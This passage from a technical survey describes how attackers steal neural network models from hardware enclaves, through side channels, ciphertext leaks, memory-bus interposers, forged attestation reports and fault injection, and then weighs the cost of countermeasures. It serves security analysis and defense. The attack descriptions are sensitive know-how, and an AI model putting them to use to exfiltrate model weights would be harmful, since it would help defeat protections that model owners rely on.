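The attacker needed only one run of the protected model for a task with two classes. With ten classes, the attacker needed at least ten runs, one per class, and built a separate yes-or-no surrogate for each class. To improve accuracy, the attacker could generate several versions of a surrogate from the same recordings and combine their votes. A query limit therefore offers almost no protection, because the attacker can watch the model during ordinary use.

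The surrogates also helped with other attacks. An attacker with suitable pictures could match the protected model's accuracy by starting from a generated CIFAR-10 surrogate and getting labels for about 15% as many examples as the owner had used for training. An attacker starting from scratch needed labels for at least 80% as many. Membership inference was right 57% to 66% of the time with the surrogates and 67% to 81% of the time with the real weights.

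The evidence is weaker for models that ran entirely inside the enclave. The tool for recording these models' memory in detail didn't work with AMD's current firmware, so Yuan and colleagues simulated the recordings. The attack still worked when the simulated recordings missed 63 of every 64 memory writes, so it doesn't seem to need perfect measurements. Yuan and colleagues did use an existing attack tool for the vision transformers, but only the attention layers of those models were in the enclave. The tasks were also fairly simple, with at most ten classes.

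The attack would be harder to apply to other hardware. According to Park and colleagues, software can't read SGX's ciphertext even with full control of the operating system, so an attacker would have to tap the memory physically. They add that a microcode patch can block one of the methods HyperTheft uses on AMD processors.

The same leak can expose a user's data. *CipherSteal* (2025) describes how to recover a network's inputs from ciphertext without knowing the network's architecture or weights. This threatens people who send data to someone else's server, but a phone's owner who used the attack on their own device would only recover data they already have, such as their photographs.

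The next table compares the side-channel attacks:

| Attack | What the attacker observed | Model in an enclave? | What the attacker recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Processor cache | No | Architecture |
| Liu, Yuan and colleagues | Processor cache | No | Architecture |
| *DeepTheft* | Power readings available to software | No | Architecture |
| Liu and Wang | Power use of a Jetson Nano | None reported | Architecture |
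| Batina and colleagues | Power, radiation and timing | No | Architecture and weights |
| Park and colleagues | Timing of instructions | Yes, Intel SGX | Architecture |
| Spielman and colleagues | Number of instructions and memory pages used | Yes, Intel SGX | First-layer weights |
| Yuan and colleagues | Changes in encrypted memory | Yes, AMD SEV (partly simulated) | Working surrogate |

None of them recovered a model from a phone's enclave. Most would also be hard to repeat. Nayan and colleagues list 14 attacks that intercept traces of this kind, only three of which had published code. They reproduced two of the attacks, but neither worked on models from real apps.

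### Bugs in processors and in the secure world

Some attacks read an enclave's data instead of inferring it from traces. In 2018, Van Bulck and colleagues published Foreshadow, an attack on SGX that exploited speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by starting work on instructions before checking whether they are allowed to run. Foreshadow used this to read enclave data from the cache. The researchers also recovered the key that a machine uses to sign attestation reports. Intel responded with microcode updates and issued new attestation keys to updated machines, so a server could tell them from vulnerable ones.

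Phones have had similar problems. In 2019, Keegan Ryan, a researcher at the security company NCC Group, recovered a private signing key from Qualcomm's version of TrustZone on a Nexus 5X. The attack required control of the normal world, from which it measured side effects of the secure world's calculations. Qualcomm issued a fix. The attack shows that software outside a phone's secure world can sometimes extract a secret from it, although this key didn't protect a neural network.

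Programming mistakes are another weakness. In 2020, Cerdeira and colleagues surveyed TrustZone systems from five suppliers, including Qualcomm and Huawei, and found critical bugs. Some of the systems also lacked memory protections that had long been standard in ordinary operating systems.

Fixing a bug doesn't protect a phone that still accepts the old software. In 2024, Busch, Mao and Payer examined more than 35,000 trusted applications from phone firmware and found that phone makers often failed to block old versions with known flaws. The researchers broke into the secure worlds of two fully updated devices by loading such versions. A phone's owner is well placed to carry out this attack because they control the normal world and can take as long as they like.

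How a TrustZone bug affects a protected model depends on the design. With TZ-LLM, a bug in another trusted application shouldn't expose the model unless it also gives the attacker control of the secure operating system. With ASGARD, a TrustZone bug unrelated to ASGARD could leak the model, because the secure world can read the hypervisor's memory.

### Tapping the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on server TEEs, each using an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

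WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, records the encrypted data that passes between an Intel server processor and its memory. The encryption is deterministic, so repeated values are visible, as in HyperTheft. The researchers used these repetitions to recover an SGX attestation key. Battering RAM, from a group led by KU Leuven, uses an interposer that cost about $50 to redirect memory requests, which let its developers read and change protected data on Intel and AMD servers. TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to DDR5, the newer kind of memory in current servers. It recovered attestation keys from Intel machines and other secret keys from AMD machines, all with the latest updates. The equipment for WireTap and TEE.fail cost less than $1,000.

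HyperTheft and the interposer attacks exploit related weaknesses, but a cryptographic key is in one respect easier to steal than a model. The key has only a few hundred bits and the attacker knows exactly how the software uses it, whereas a model has millions of weights, which its intermediate results reveal only indirectly. An attacker who can tap the memory may therefore do better to steal the attestation key than to study the model.

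### What a stolen attestation key would do

A model's owner relies on the signed attestation report to decide whether to send the weights. An attacker with a valid attestation key can forge this report, claiming to run the approved code and including their own public key. The signature is valid, so the server encrypts the weights with the attacker's key, and the attacker decrypts them on an ordinary computer. Even flawless enclave code doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never runs it. MLCapsule's security proof doesn't cover this attack because it assumes that nobody can forge an attestation.

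Customers usually all receive the same weights, so one forged attestation report is enough to steal the model, even if each customer is limited to one delivery. A forged report could do even more damage to Samsung's Knox service, because it could give the attacker the private key that Samsung's phones share.

Attestation keys have leaked from phones, and people who modify Android have used them to make altered phones appear genuine. Google publishes a list of keys that servers should reject. A model's owner should check this list before releasing the model to a phone, but it includes only leaks that Google has discovered, and revoking a key can't recover weights that an attacker already has. Newer Android phones also receive short-lived attestation certificates from Google, which limits how long a stolen key is useful.

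An owner could make theft riskier by delivering models only to identified customers and adding a different watermark to each copy. If a copy appeared elsewhere, the watermark might show which customer it came from. This could discourage a paying business customer, but probably not someone using a false account.

### Physical attacks and the makers' threat models

Enclave makers usually fix the flaws that software attacks exploit, but they treat many physical attacks as outside the scope of their designs. Intel and AMD both said this about the 2025 interposer attacks. Makers also leave some software leaks for developers to prevent. For example, according to Spielman and colleagues, Intel expects developers to write enclave programs whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets.

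This position is reasonable for many cloud services. The enclave mainly protects a customer's data from malicious software and remote administrators. The servers are in guarded buildings, so a physical attacker would have to get inside and install a device without being caught. Customers can also choose a cloud company they trust, and they have a contract with it.

It is much less reasonable when an enclave protects a model from the device's owner, who can open the device in private, damage several while practising, and keep trying for months. An attacker might spend $1,000 on equipment to steal a model that cost millions to develop. Attackers can also choose which device to attack, so if an app runs on 50 kinds of phone, its model is only as safe as the weakest one that the model owner's server accepts.

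The interposer attacks wouldn't transfer directly to most phones. Server memory comes in removable modules, but a phone's memory chip is usually soldered very close to the processor, often directly on top of it, so the connections are hard to reach. However, TrustZone doesn't itself encrypt memory, so an attacker who reached the connections on a phone without separate memory encryption could read the weights in plaintext. Edge devices are easier targets if their memory is accessible on the circuit board.

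Attackers can also disturb a chip instead of tapping its memory. In December 2025, the security team at Ledger, a cryptocurrency wallet maker, described an attack on MediaTek's Dimensity 7300 phone chip. They used electromagnetic pulses to disrupt the chip as it started, and gained control at its highest privilege level, above both the normal and secure worlds. The flaw is in permanent startup code, so an update can't remove it. MediaTek replied that the chip wasn't designed to resist such attacks. An attacker with the same control could probably read a neural network while it ran in the secure world, though the researchers didn't try to do so.

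A developer who relies on a phone's enclave should therefore check which attackers the enclave's maker has promised to stop. ASGARD and TZ-LLM don't cover physical attacks, but they are meant to protect a model from attackers limited to software, including most customers and any malware on the phone.

### Countermeasures and their cost

Developers can remove many side channels by writing software that performs the same instructions and memory accesses whatever the secret values are. Cryptographers have used this technique, called constant-time programming, for years. For example, a program can calculate ReLU by checking whether the input is negative and jumping to different code depending on the result, but this changes the sequence of instructions, which an attacker can count. Using a single instruction to select either zero or the input gives the same output without changing the sequence.

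Compilers often produce the safer version of ReLU by default. In the library that Spielman and colleagues attacked, the compiler produced the selecting instruction with its default settings and a jump with optimisation off. They describe this safety as accidental, since a developer could lose it by changing a setting or updating the compiler.

They found a similar mix of safe and unsafe functions elsewhere. The functions they checked in TensorFlow's version for ordinary processors did not have this leak, but PyTorch's sigmoid function did. PyTorch's softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, was safe only if the processor reported that it supported certain fast instructions. An SGX enclave usually has to get this information from the operating system, so an attacker who controls the operating system can report that the instructions are unavailable and make PyTorch use the unsafe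 version.

Constant-time software can be fast, because the instructions that process many numbers at once also tend to avoid jumps. The greater burden is checking the whole program, including the mathematical libraries, and rechecking it after each update. Some instructions may also take longer with certain numbers, so counting instructions isn't a complete test.

Constant-time programming doesn't stop every attack. HyperTheft worked against networks whose sequence of operations was already the same for every set of weights, because it observed the values in memory instead. The sequence still depends on the network's architecture, and hiding the architecture would require dummy layers or extra calculations, which slow down every query.

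Intel has made single-stepping harder with AEX-Notify, a feature that notifies an enclave when it has been interrupted. The enclave can then load the memory it needs in advance and run more than one instruction before the next interruption. This prevents an attacker from counting instructions precisely. But developers have to turn it on, only recent processors have it, and an attacker can still see which pages of memory the enclave requests.

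Oblivious RAM can hide those requests too, by continually moving data around so that the pattern of accesses looks unrelated to what the program is doing. Each real access requires many extra ones, and Spielman and colleagues consider the overhead prohibitive. The slowdown would be especially hard to accept for a large model, which already spends much of its time reading weights from memory.

Limiting the inputs is a less demanding defense. The SGX attack on weights depends on sending extremely large or small numbers, so an attacker might recover the weights only partially if the enclave rescales its inputs or runs a quantized model that accepts only a narrow range. Spielman and colleagues regard input and query limits as useful additions to secure software, but not as substitutes for it.

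To counter ciphertext leaks, the hardware could add fresh randomness each time it encrypts a value. Yuan and colleagues say that one such proposal slowed AMD's system considerably and that makers haven't adopted it. Intel's newer TEE for virtual machines returns zeros when outside software tries to read its encrypted memory, which blocks the software attack but not an interposer. Yuan and colleagues also propose adding a tiny random number to each intermediate result before writing it to memory, so that equal results rarely produce equal ciphertext. Neural networks usually tolerate small errors, so the loss of accuracy might be slight, but the owner may have to train the model to cope with the added noise.

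Small devices have the least computing power to spare for protection. A chip can defend against power measurements by splitting each secret value into random parts and calculating with them separately, which multiplies the work. A survey of microcontrollers cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues concludes that this technique, called masking, requires too much computation for such chips. The survey considers secure boot practical, but secure boot only stops the device from starting unauthorised software, and an attacker can measure power use without changing the software.
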